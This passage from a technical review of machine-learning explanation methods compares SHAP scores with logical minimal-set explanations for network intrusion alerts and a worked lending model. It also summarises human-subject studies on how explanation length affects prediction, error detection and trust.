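The minimal sets were clearly shorter than the SHAP lists, but how much shorter depends on how one counts. The comparison counted every positive SHAP score, however small, because any cut-off would have been arbitrary. It left out all negative scores, so the complete SHAP attributions were even longer. An analyst could look at only the ten largest SHAP scores, which would be a shorter list than any of the MSA sets but would not guarantee the alert. A stricter test would fix features in order of their SHAP scores until they guaranteed the alert, then compare the length of that list with a minimal set.

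The guarantee can make a set longer than it needs to be in practice, because it must also hold for impossible inputs. In 5G-NIDD, for example, total bytes are the sum of the bytes sent in each direction, but the prediction must hold even for combinations where the three numbers don't add up. Interventional SHAP also evaluates impossible combinations, but it averages over them, while a single one can force VoTE-XAI to keep another value in the set. Requiring the prediction to hold only with high probability can shorten the set.

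Finding every minimal set takes much longer than finding one. VoTE-XAI needed 0.5 to 9 seconds per alert on 5G-NIDD and 0.6 to 1.8 seconds on PFCP, and it found hundreds of sets for each alert. On MSA, the full search took about 17 hours per attack type on average, so Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani set a one-hour time limit. They suggest using a single set for a live response and the full search for later investigation.

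### Variation within an attack type

A SYN flood overwhelms a server with requests to open connections. In the SYN-flood alerts, the SHAP score for mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28 and averaged 3.80. By contrast, total bytes scored 5.99 in every alert for an ICMP flood, which uses ping requests. But Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani report large fluctuations in all three datasets and conclude that VoTE-XAI's explanations are more stable.

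The researchers measured stability differently for the two methods. For SHAP, they used each feature's lowest, average and highest scores, and for VoTE-XAI, the share of minimal sets that contain the feature. On 5G-NIDD, the flow's sequence number was in every minimal set for seven of the eight attack types and in 85% of the sets for the eighth. If SHAP were measured in a similar way, mean packet size would count as perfectly stable, because its score was positive in every SYN-flood alert. Minimal sets contain no scores, so VoTE-XAI has no score sizes that could vary.

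Two alerts for the same type of attack can also differ considerably. If one flood uses much larger packets than another, SHAP may be right to score packet size differently. The range from 1.05 to 8.28 therefore can't show how often SHAP gives conflicting scores to nearly identical alerts. Measuring that would require comparing each alert with its nearest neighbour, using one minimal set for each and the same order of deletion.

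The study also measured length on one minimal set per alert, but stability across all minimal sets. On PFCP, the shortest gap between packets sent in the forward direction appeared in 93–100% of the minimal sets, but other leading features appeared in only 33–38%. An analyst who wants a short explanation sees just one set per alert, and two sets for the same type of attack may have little in common apart from that gap. The frequencies for MSA are less certain because the one-hour limit cut the search short.

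### Different features for the same alert

VoTE-XAI missed none of SHAP's top-ranked features, but this is fairly easy to achieve with hundreds of minimal sets per alert. The two methods often disagreed about whether the features in VoTE-XAI's sets were important. For one kind of port scan, the remaining lifetime of packets from the destination appeared in 97% of the minimal sets and total bytes in 91.6%, but both had an average SHAP score of about zero.

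Some of these zeros may come from leaving out negative scores. For example, a model might raise an alert when the sum of two independent effects is above zero. The first effect is equally likely to be +3 or −3, and the second is equally likely to be −4, −1 or +5. In the case to explain, they are +3 and −1. Both effects average zero, so their SHAP scores are also +3 and −1. The second feature lowers the total, so the study's count would leave it out. But the minimal set that guarantees the alert has to include it, because if the second effect were −4, the total would be −1 and there would be no alert.

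Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that SHAP overlooks features that matter for security. One of their examples is the time between the first two steps of opening a connection, which earlier research treats as a sign of scanning or abuse. This feature was in 86–94% of the minimal sets for three attack types but had SHAP scores near zero. The minimal sets for 37 false alarms in 5G-NIDD lacked this feature and others about the route and the handshake. An analyst might use that absence to recognise a false alarm, but the study didn't test this.

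However, a logical guarantee about the model can't show that the model has learned the right signs of an attack. Both methods rank the flow's sequence number among the most important features. If that number reflects the order in which researchers recorded the traffic, the model may have learned something about the dataset instead of the attacks, and a VoTE-XAI explanation that includes the number would still be correct about the model.

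### The formal objection to SHAP

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva use minimal sets to argue that SHAP is wrong even when it is calculated exactly. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it is in at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Every relevant feature is also in some minimal set of changes that could overturn the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore expect a sound explanation method to give irrelevant features a score of zero and relevant ones a non-zero score.

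SHAP can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score and a relevant feature a score of zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows this with a yes-or-no version of the lending model. A firm just over five years old with a bad record and good collateral gets a bad prediction. Its only minimal set is its record and age, so collateral is irrelevant, yet it has a SHAP score of 1/4, or 1/8 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. In the worked example, age is relevant for the firm with two good marks but scores zero.

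Collateral also scores 1/4 for the firm with two good marks, but Huang and Marques-Silva's criterion allows this because record and collateral together form a minimal set. Amoukou and colleagues would object in both cases, since collateral isn't in the formula for older firms. So critics who agree that SHAP gives unused features too much credit can still disagree about which features are unused.

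To see how common these failures are, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* checks all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features:

| Failure | Functions with at least one affected instance |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score while a relevant one scores zero | 4.0% |

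These percentages overstate how often the problem occurs, because a function is counted if even one of its 16 instances shows a failure. The paper found 105,184 cases of the second failure among about a million instances, so it affected at most a tenth of them. The third failure affected at most 4%.

In the decision trees trained on six datasets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of instances, depending on the tree. No relevant feature scored zero in any of these trees.

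*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with these failures exist for any number of features above two or three. The failures are therefore not limited to tiny models, but the proof doesn't show how often they occur in large ones such as the 5G detectors.

### Corrected scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, keep the Shapley formula but change what it divides. A set of features gets the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't:

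$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A feature then gets credit only when adding it makes an insufficient set of features sufficient. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Their example is a small tree that returns 1 if the first feature is 1, and otherwise returns −1/2 or 3/2, depending on the second. For an instance in which both features are 1, ordinary SHAP gives the first feature 0 and the second 1/4, while the corrected scores are 1 and 0.

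In the lending model, the correction removes the 1/4 for the irrelevant collateral. The firm with the bad record gets (1/2, 0, 1/2) for record, collateral and age. For the firms with two good marks, it makes the explanations denser without reducing the conflict:

| Firm with two good marks | Ordinary SHAP | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Just over five | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
| Just under five | (1/4, 3/4, 0) | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) |

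Each list now has three non-zero scores instead of two, because all three features are relevant. The scores for record and collateral still differ by 1/2 between the firms.

Corrected scores also lose information. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down, or whether the decision was narrow or clear. For some types of classifier, ordinary SHAP scores can be calculated efficiently, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

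Their alternative, sSHAP, takes less computation. It replaces the model with one that returns 1 if the prediction is the same as for the explained case and 0 otherwise, then runs ordinary SHAP. In six small trees from earlier work on SHAP's failures, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances with SHAP and in none with sSHAP, but sSHAP isn't guaranteed to avoid this error in general. If the model already answers only yes or no, the replacement can change only the signs of the scores.

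Another way to save time is to test sufficiency on a sample. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, count a set of features as sufficient if every row in the sample that matches its values has the same prediction. Their program, nuSHAP, took between 1.5 and 49 seconds per case on 11 datasets. They compared its top five features with SHAP's on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same order. The average score was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on census data and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits.

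Marques-Silva and colleagues take the low overlap as evidence that SHAP is misleading, but this assumes that nuSHAP's ranking is correct, and the sample can distort that ranking too. If every value in the sample is unique, no two rows share a value for any feature, so every feature is sufficient by itself and all get the same score. Conditional SHAP has the same problem with unique measurements, and Marques-Silva and colleagues use the same kind of remedy, counting similar values as equal.

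### Average influence or logical guarantee

The objection is much weaker if SHAP scores are supposed to measure average influence rather than what a prediction logically requires. For the firm with the bad record, good collateral does raise the average prediction as long as the firm's age is unknown. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani similarly distinguish statistical methods, which estimate which features influence the output and by how much, from logical methods, which identify the values that justify it. Disagreement between SHAP and VoTE-XAI therefore does not prove that either is wrong.

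*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* anticipates this defence and quotes earlier work on Shapley explanations, which says that a feature with no influence gets a score of zero. This is true of SHAP if "no influence" is meant in the sense of the null-player axiom. The axiom doesn't apply to collateral, even where Huang and Marques-Silva call that feature irrelevant, so collateral's non-zero score doesn't contradict the claim.

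A feature that scores zero can still matter to the prediction, though. The same paper describes the usual reading of a zero as "no contribution", but that reading is wrong for age in the lending model. An analyst could make the same mistake with a network feature that scores zero, and a minimal set containing that feature would correct the mistake.

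## Experiments with people given short and long explanations

The logical explanations for the 5G alerts were shorter than the SHAP lists, but that is an advantage only if people use short explanations better. Whether they do depends on the task, such as predicting what the model will do, noticing its errors or making a good decision. An explanation can also satisfy people without helping them do any of these. Most of the experiments on length used explanations other than SHAP, so they provide only indirect evidence about SHAP.

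### Why a long list might be hard to use

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Tim Miller, reviews social science research on how people explain things to each other. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event and select a few causes instead. They also explain by contrast, so "Why was I refused?" usually means "Why was I refused when my colleague wasn't?" *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg, adds that contrastive questions are often easier to answer because the answer can leave out everything the two cases have in common.

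Kumar and colleagues use this research against Shapley explanations, which average over contrasts with every possible set of known features. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows longer wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has one of two mutations. People prefer to explain the longer wings by the temperature, even if they know which mutation the beetle has, because the temperature was necessary and either mutation would have been enough. If the reference beetle has neither the right temperature nor a mutation, the temperature and the beetle's one mutation each get a Shapley value of 1/2. A defender of SHAP could instead choose a reference beetle with the same mutation at the wrong temperature, and the temperature would then get the full 1. SHAP can therefore answer a contrastive question, but only if someone picks the reference population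 to match it.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, expected SHAP to relieve this limit by directing people to the few features that matter in a complicated case. Limited working memory is therefore a reason to avoid long SHAP lists, but also a reason to prefer SHAP to a raw table of features.

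Readers also have to add up the small scores to see their combined effect. Suppose the three largest scores are +0.20, +0.15 and +0.10, and fifteen others are −0.03 each. The three add up to +0.45 and the fifteen to −0.45, so the prediction is exactly average. A reader who stops after the first three will think it is well above average.

These arguments don't determine how short an explanation should be. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) criticises researchers for favouring sparse explanations based on intuition, and reports that the lengths they propose range from one or two features to 30.

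### Predicting what the model will do

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, but the model used either two of them or all eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for all the ordinary apartments.

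In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw two coefficients guessed much better than those who saw eight. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations of the participants' average errors in the first experiment (1,250 participants) and about 1.2 in the second, which repeated it with 750 participants and lower prices. People who saw eight coefficients guessed slightly worse than people who used the same eight-feature model without seeing its coefficients, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

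This is good evidence for short models but weaker evidence for shortened explanations. The two-feature model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot and subtracts $260,000, so anyone who sees it can calculate the prediction exactly. The two largest scores from an eight-feature SHAP list aren't enough to calculate it. Those scores also describe only one apartment, while the model's coefficients apply to every apartment.

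Lage and colleagues varied length more directly. Their explanations were sets of rules of 2, 5 or 10 lines that supposedly described the food preferences or medical treatments of aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions, 128 of them in the two experiments on length. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than two. The paper's text and table differ on which setting had a statistically significant effect on time. Length had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed.

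The type of question mattered more than the length of the explanation. Participants had the most trouble saying whether a recommendation would still be right if one input changed. In the length experiments, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer this question than to predict the recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were less than a quarter as high. A loan applicant who wonders what would happen with a better payment record is asking the same kind of question.

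In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's prediction, or its new prediction after a small change to the input. Accuracy fell as the number of operations in the calculation rose. Adding up a long list of SHAP scores also takes many operations, but the study tested models that people ran by hand, not SHAP lists.

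There is little direct evidence about SHAP for this outcome. Weerts and colleagues mention an experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) in which Shapley-based explanations significantly improved people's predictions of a model's behaviour. Lundberg and Lee instead tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does. In one problem, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earn $5, one dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. The Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and $0. In the other, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. The Shapley value for the patient with both is 1 for each symptom. The most common answers, from 52 and 30 people respectively, agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This supports the Shapley value as a way to divide credit among two or three inputs, but these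 problems were too small to test whether people understand a list of thirty.

### Noticing its errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included in their experiments an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicts a price of $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds value for each bathroom and doesn't account for how unusual the combination is. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's coefficients corrected this error less than people who didn't. The number of features had a less consistent effect, with p-values of 0.29, 0.045 and 0.001 in the first three experiments, and the researchers did not consider this effect strong.

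The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, all 800 participants used the two-feature model, and half of them also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, by about a third of a standard deviation, but there was no significant difference among those who also saw the warning. The researchers call this information overload, although the explanation had only two coefficients and a constant. Shortening it would hardly have helped, but adding one sentence about the unusual case did. In the third experiment, people estimated the prices before they saw the model, and the visible coefficients did no measurable harm.

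Weerts and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about SHAP. Their participants saw cases that a random forest had classified as positive and judged whether each classification was wrong, much as an analyst does with alerts. In the first experiment, 102 students judged census records with five features, first without SHAP scores and then with them. They were right 59% of the time without the scores and 61% with them. A further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points.

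Mental effort was also about the same, at 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it on a nine-point scale. The comparison left out two SHAP tasks because they took significantly less effort than the others, and this exclusion may have hidden a benefit.

The second experiment used 13 features to predict students' maths results, with 57 participants. It again found no significant effect on accuracy, but its confidence interval runs from roughly half the odds of a correct answer to more than double, so it can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The more informative result is what participants wrote about their reasons:

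| Feature | SHAP score | Replies that mention it, without SHAP | Replies that mention it, with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absences (case A2) | 0.08 | 10% | 38% |
| Previous failures | 0.05 | 25% | 44% |
| Plans for higher education | −0.08 | 6% | 30% |
| Absences (case B3) | 0.04 | 10% | 36% |
| Paid maths classes | −0.01 | 4% | 25% |

The researchers conclude that large scores draw attention to features people would otherwise ignore. But the score for paid classes was tiny compared with the largest scores in these data, which were usually between 0.07 and 0.11, so even a negligible score may attract attention. Chance may explain some of the differences, because each percentage comes from 16 to 30 replies and the researchers looked closely only at words whose frequency had changed a lot.

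Weerts and colleagues also found no case in which SHAP made people stop considering a feature. They had hoped it would narrow attention to a few features, but it seems to have led people to consider more. If that holds more generally, each extra score in a dense list adds both reading time and another feature to think about. Testing this would require comparing a long SHAP list with a shortened one for the same case, which neither experiment did.

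*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) varied the number of features and asked people to pick the more accurate of two models. The estimated effect of the number of features was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06, so there was no sign that shorter explanations help. The test also included a control explainer that returned random scores. On one version of the data, people who saw the random scores still chose correctly 60.2% of the time, probably because they picked the model with the lower displayed error. Without the control, 60% could have looked like evidence that the explanation worked.

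### Deciding well

People who had a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people who didn't, but they would have done even better by simply following its predictions. In three experiments, people who saw a two-feature model and its coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model without seeing its coefficients.

People who saw the longest display, with all eight coefficients, made larger errors in their own price estimates than the other groups given a model. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.45 in the second. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but chance is less likely to explain the result because it appeared in both experiments. For decisions, the evidence supports avoiding long explanations more strongly than it supports providing short ones.

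People can also make bad decisions because they trust an explanation they don't understand. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists who used the SHAP software. Many misunderstood the scores but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. A shorter list of scores wouldn't correct that misunderstanding.

Recent studies are closer to real uses of SHAP but don't isolate the effect of explanation length. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) measures accuracy and cognitive load in loan decisions. Its explanations list a SHAP score for every attribute of the loan request, so it doesn't test shortened lists. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), participants interpret a KernelSHAP explanation and two other kinds of explanation, either one after another or all together. With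 only ten people in each group, the study could detect only a very large difference.

### Feeling satisfied

People find longer explanations harder. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, each extra line raised the difficulty rating by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, so a ten-line explanation was rated about 0.4 points harder than a two-line one. The participants were crowdworkers who earned more per hour if they finished faster, which may have made them less patient with long explanations.

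People don't always prefer the shortest explanation, though. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* describes a series of studies in which people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features much higher than those that changed only one.

The format of an explanation may matter less than designers expect. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with a program that suggests which settings to try next, and each received one of three kinds of explanation. Overall task load didn't differ significantly between the three (p = 0.89). Among people given explanations written as rules, average mental demand fell from 64.1 out of 100 before the explanations to 59.4 with them, though practice may account for some of the drop. By contrast, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast-cancer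 diagnosis with increasingly detailed explanations, concludes that concise, visually clear explanations are the most promising way to reduce mental load.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations should offer under the EU's data protection law, reports experts' opinions on SHAP itself. Some participants called a SHAP plot "somewhat useful", and others found it uninformative or too difficult. Two thought that SHAP explanations might mislead. Yet one participant pointed out that customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to ask further questions. A long list may serve that purpose better than a short one.

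### What a short list can hide

People's satisfaction with a short explanation is a poor test of whether it leaves out too much. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) studied image classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts, and showed people the five concepts that contributed most. These five often accounted for 60–70% of the decision in a sparse model, but only a few percent in a dense one. Even so, people did not find the sparse models' explanations clearly more reasonable than the dense models'. The five concepts were often similar in both kinds of model, and people were not shown how much was missing.

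*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) gave people five randomly chosen features of an image classifier, with their coefficients, and asked them to predict its behaviour. When the classifier's final layer was dense, they were right 35.6% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Five features are too small a part of a dense layer to be much use. A top-five SHAP list for a model with hundreds of features could have the same problem, although it would contain the features with the largest scores rather than randomly chosen ones.

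*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compares six ways to explain a loan refusal, some with a few key features and others with all relevant factors. It hypothesizes that people value a selection more if it matches what they already believe, while a fuller explanation tends to reduce bias. A short list could therefore please an applicant by confirming a mistaken belief. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which complete explanations were important for understanding how a recommender system worked.

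In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on the AI significantly more when they saw counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values than when they saw no explanation. Explanations that gave a single value had no significant effect. When the researchers hid key features of the case, the effect of the ranges disappeared, and all groups, including the one without explanations, followed the AI in most scenarios. People who lack the facts to check a prediction may follow it regardless of the explanation.

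Even a complete explanation with a single score can mislead. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one feature, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average prediction is 0. Someone with $x=1$ gets a prediction of 2, so the feature's SHAP score is +2. This person may well try to raise $x$ further because it is above average and has a large positive score, but any change to $x$ would lower the prediction.

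### Conflicting explanations

A limited search found no experiment in which people saw conflicting SHAP scores for two similar cases. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers. People who see conflicting SHAP scores might likewise become more careful about applying one person's scores to another.

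This result may not carry over to SHAP, for two reasons. A chatbot's user can see the whole inconsistent explanation on one screen, but a loan applicant normally sees only one of the conflicting lists. Also, an inconsistency in a chatbot's explanation is a good reason to doubt its answer, whereas two conflicting SHAP lists can both be correct, so people who noticed the conflict might reject explanations that accurately describe the model.

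The two lending firms from the worked example would make a simple test. Half of the participants would see only the older firm's scores, and the other half would see both firms' scores. Everyone would then say how the younger firm's prediction would change if its payment record turned bad. It would stay at 1, but someone who applied the older firm's scores would expect a large fall.

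## Two changes to SHAP itself: nearby reference data and a limit on non-zero scores

A lender can try to shorten SHAP explanations by changing the calculation in two ways. It can compare each applicant mainly with similar applicants, so that features that matter only for dissimilar applicants no longer receive scores. Or it can keep comparing each applicant with everyone and allow only a few non-zero scores. Either change can also make the explanations of two similar applicants conflict more.

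### Weighting the reference population

In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Sahra Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP. It keeps the Shapley formula but gives each reference row a weight that falls with its distance from the instance. The value of a set $S$ of known features becomes

$$v_x(S)=\frac{\sum_{b\in E} d(b_{\bar S},x_{\bar S})\,f(x_S,b_{\bar S})}{\sum_{b\in E} d(b_{\bar S},x_{\bar S})},\qquad d(b_{\bar S},x_{\bar S})=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(b_{\bar S},x_{\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

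where $D$ is the distance between the row and the instance in the unknown features, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A row at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and a row twice as far away has a weight of 0.02.

This weighted average is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a standard way to estimate a curve at one point from the observations around it. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues prove that it is also an importance-sampling estimator, which weights rows from the whole population so that they represent the neighbourhood. The link to Nadaraya-Watson also explains the effect of a very narrow kernel. The estimator evaluates the curve at the instance itself, so a perfect estimate of every set value would be $f(x)$, and every score would be zero.

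The scores add up to the prediction minus the weighted average for the neighbourhood, so their total depends on the kernel width. A very wide kernel gives ordinary SHAP scores, and as the width approaches zero, so do all the scores. Because scores for different widths are on different scales, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest dividing them by their standard deviation or by the sum of their absolute values before comparing them. They also recommend plotting the scores over a range of widths, which takes no further runs of the model because only the weights change.

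The Shapley axioms still hold for the weighted set values, but a feature that the model ignores may no longer be a null player. Suppose the reference rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the model returns the value of the first feature, and we explain (0, 0). $\sigma$ is set so that a difference of 1 in one feature halves a row's weight. When neither feature is known, the second row has a weight of 1/4 and the average output is 1/5. When only the second feature is known, only the difference in the first feature affects the weight, so the second row has a weight of 1/2 and the average output is 1/3. The scores are −4/15 for the first feature and +1/15 for the second, although the model never uses the second feature.

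Measuring distance over the whole row avoids this problem, because each reference row then has the same weight for every set of features. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that ordinary interventional SHAP is a plain average of the scores against each single reference row. With whole-row distances, Neighbourhood SHAP is a weighted average of those same scores.

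### Evidence for local scores

The simplest demonstration uses a model that returns $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2=2$, the output is 8 when $x_1$ is positive and −4 when it is not. On each side of the boundary at $x_1=0$, ordinary SHAP gives $x_1$ the same score however far the instance is from the boundary. Under Neighbourhood SHAP, the score shrinks with distance, which is appropriate if the explanation is meant to show what would change for similar cases.

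Local and ordinary SHAP scores can have opposite signs for the same case. For one unusually warm hour in bike-rental data, temperature had a positive score under ordinary SHAP and a negative one with a narrow kernel. Rentals rise with temperature across the data (a correlation of +0.47), but the correlation was −0.08 among hours of similar warmth. For one dwelling in the Boston housing data, the share of low-status residents had a negative ordinary score and a positive local one. The correlations were −0.76 overall and +0.15 in nearby data. The local correlations are weak, but their signs match those of the local scores.

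Nearby reference rows also produce fewer impossible combinations. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built a model that used only race on realistic inputs and an unrelated feature on the artificial ones that SHAP tends to create. With $\sigma=0.5$, the unrelated feature had no effect on the scores of the ten people tested. In another test on four datasets, scores from narrow kernels predicted the model's output in small neighbourhoods better than scores from wide ones. The advantage was smaller with more features, probably because distances are less informative in many dimensions.

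There is less evidence for sparsity. For images of handwritten eights, the local scores clustered around the pen strokes, while the ordinary scores were blurrier. But Ghalebikesabi and colleagues did not count non-zero scores, and a test that masked pixels found no significant advantage for the local scores. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) supports the claim for images, reporting that a version of SHAP that used only small changes to the image discarded unimportant features, while the usual version hardly did.

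A small example from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, however, shows that a narrow kernel can shrink the scores without making the list any sparser. The model returns $x_3$ if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is above 1 and zero otherwise, and all three features equal 1.001. Ordinary SHAP gives 0.090, 0.090 and 0.819, and Neighbourhood SHAP gives 0.063, 0.074 and 0.079. The local scores are smaller, but none is zero, and the largest makes up 37% of the total instead of 82%.

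### What later work made of it

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, say that Neighbourhood SHAP describes the model's local behaviour, not each feature's causal contribution to the prediction. Their own method, ManifoldShap, evaluates the model only inside a chosen region, such as the part of the input space where data are common. They found that a smaller region protects better against odd behaviour on unrealistic inputs but moves the scores further from what each feature does by itself. In one test, the model used only the first of two correlated features. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature higher in 4% of cases, and ordinary interventional SHAP never did. After the researchers changed the model outside the realistic region, the error rates were about 10% for ManifoldShap and over 50% for interventional SHAP.

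*GRANITE* (2026) replaces the kernel with fixed regions, dividing the cases so that different explanation methods agree within each region. On bike-rental data, it split the cases by hour and temperature.

Amoukou and Brunel question whether regions should be based on closeness in the inputs. One of their test models returns $x_1+x_2$ on one side of a switch and $x_3+x_4$ on the other, and they checked whether each method's top two features were the two in use. Their method R-LOCO found 97% of these features when it grouped cases by how much each feature mattered, and 89% when it grouped them by input distance. SHAP found 41%, fewer than the 50% found by a method that gives every case the same scores. They did not test Neighbourhood SHAP, but it has the same weakness, because its distances also include features unrelated to the switch. However, R-LOCO measures importance by squared differences,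 so its grouping cannot separate two regions in which a feature has equally strong but opposite effects.

### The lending model with nearby firms

In the lending model, $f=g\,x_1+(1-g)\,x_2$, the switch is the firm's age. Suppose the kernel applies only to age, and let $p$ be the share of the neighbourhood's weight that belongs to firms over five. For an applicant with two good marks, knowing only the payment record now gives an average prediction of $p$ instead of 1/2, and knowing only the collateral gives $1-p$. The other set values stay the same, so the scores are

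$$\phi_1=\frac{p+g}{2},\qquad \phi_2=1-\frac{p+g}{2},\qquad \phi_3=0$$

If a firm's age differs from five years by much more than the kernel width, its whole neighbourhood is on one side of the switch. Older firms then get (1, 0, 0) and younger ones get (0, 1, 0). The unused mark no longer gets 1/4, so each list has a single non-zero score. If half the neighbourhood is on each side of the switch, $p$ is 1/2 and the scores are the original (3/4, 1/4, 0) and (1/4, 3/4, 0).

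The result for the two firms eight days apart, four days on either side of the switch, depends on the width. The table is based on the assumptions that $g$ is a sharp step and that firms of every age near five are equally common.

| Kernel width | Scores, older firm | Scores, younger firm | Difference in the record's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 0.51 |
| 8 days | (0.88, 0.12, 0) | (0.12, 0.88, 0) | 0.76 |
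| 4 days | (0.96, 0.04, 0) | (0.04, 0.96, 0) | 0.92 |
| 2 days | (1.00, 0.00, 0) | (0.00, 1.00, 0) | 1.00 |

Each step towards a sparser list widens the gap between the two firms, until it is about twice as large as under ordinary SHAP. Using nearby reference data can therefore make explanations sparser but also make them conflict more. It also requires a lot of data. Among 1,000 firms spread evenly over ages from zero to ten years, only about two are within four days of a given age, too few for a reliable average.

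Applying the kernel to the two marks as well shrinks all the scores, because reference firms with good marks resemble the applicant. In this model the scores all shrink by the same factor, so dividing by the sum of their absolute values, as Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest, restores the scores in the table and the whole conflict.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) instead uses counterfactual points, which are cases that get a different decision, as reference data. The older firm's scores are (2, 0, 0) if its reference row is the same firm with a bad record, and the younger firm's scores are (0, 2, 0) if its reference row is the same firm with bad collateral. These lists are just as sparse and even further apart.

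Smoothed SHAP, also from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and averages the ordinary SHAP scores of nearby cases. With a wide kernel over age, both firms get (1/2, 1/2, 0). This removes the conflict but hides the real difference between the firms, and neither list is sparse. Smoothing can also reveal a conflict. For one person in census data, age had a positive score and education a negative one, but both signs reversed after smoothing because similar people tended to get the opposite explanation.

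### Shapley values as a regression

To limit the number of non-zero scores, it helps to write SHAP as a fitting problem. Each set of features has a value, and we look for scores whose sums come as close as possible to those values:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S\ne\varnothing,N} w(S)\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

subject to the condition that all the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average prediction. The solution is exactly the list of Shapley values. KernelSHAP solves the same problem with a sample of the sets.

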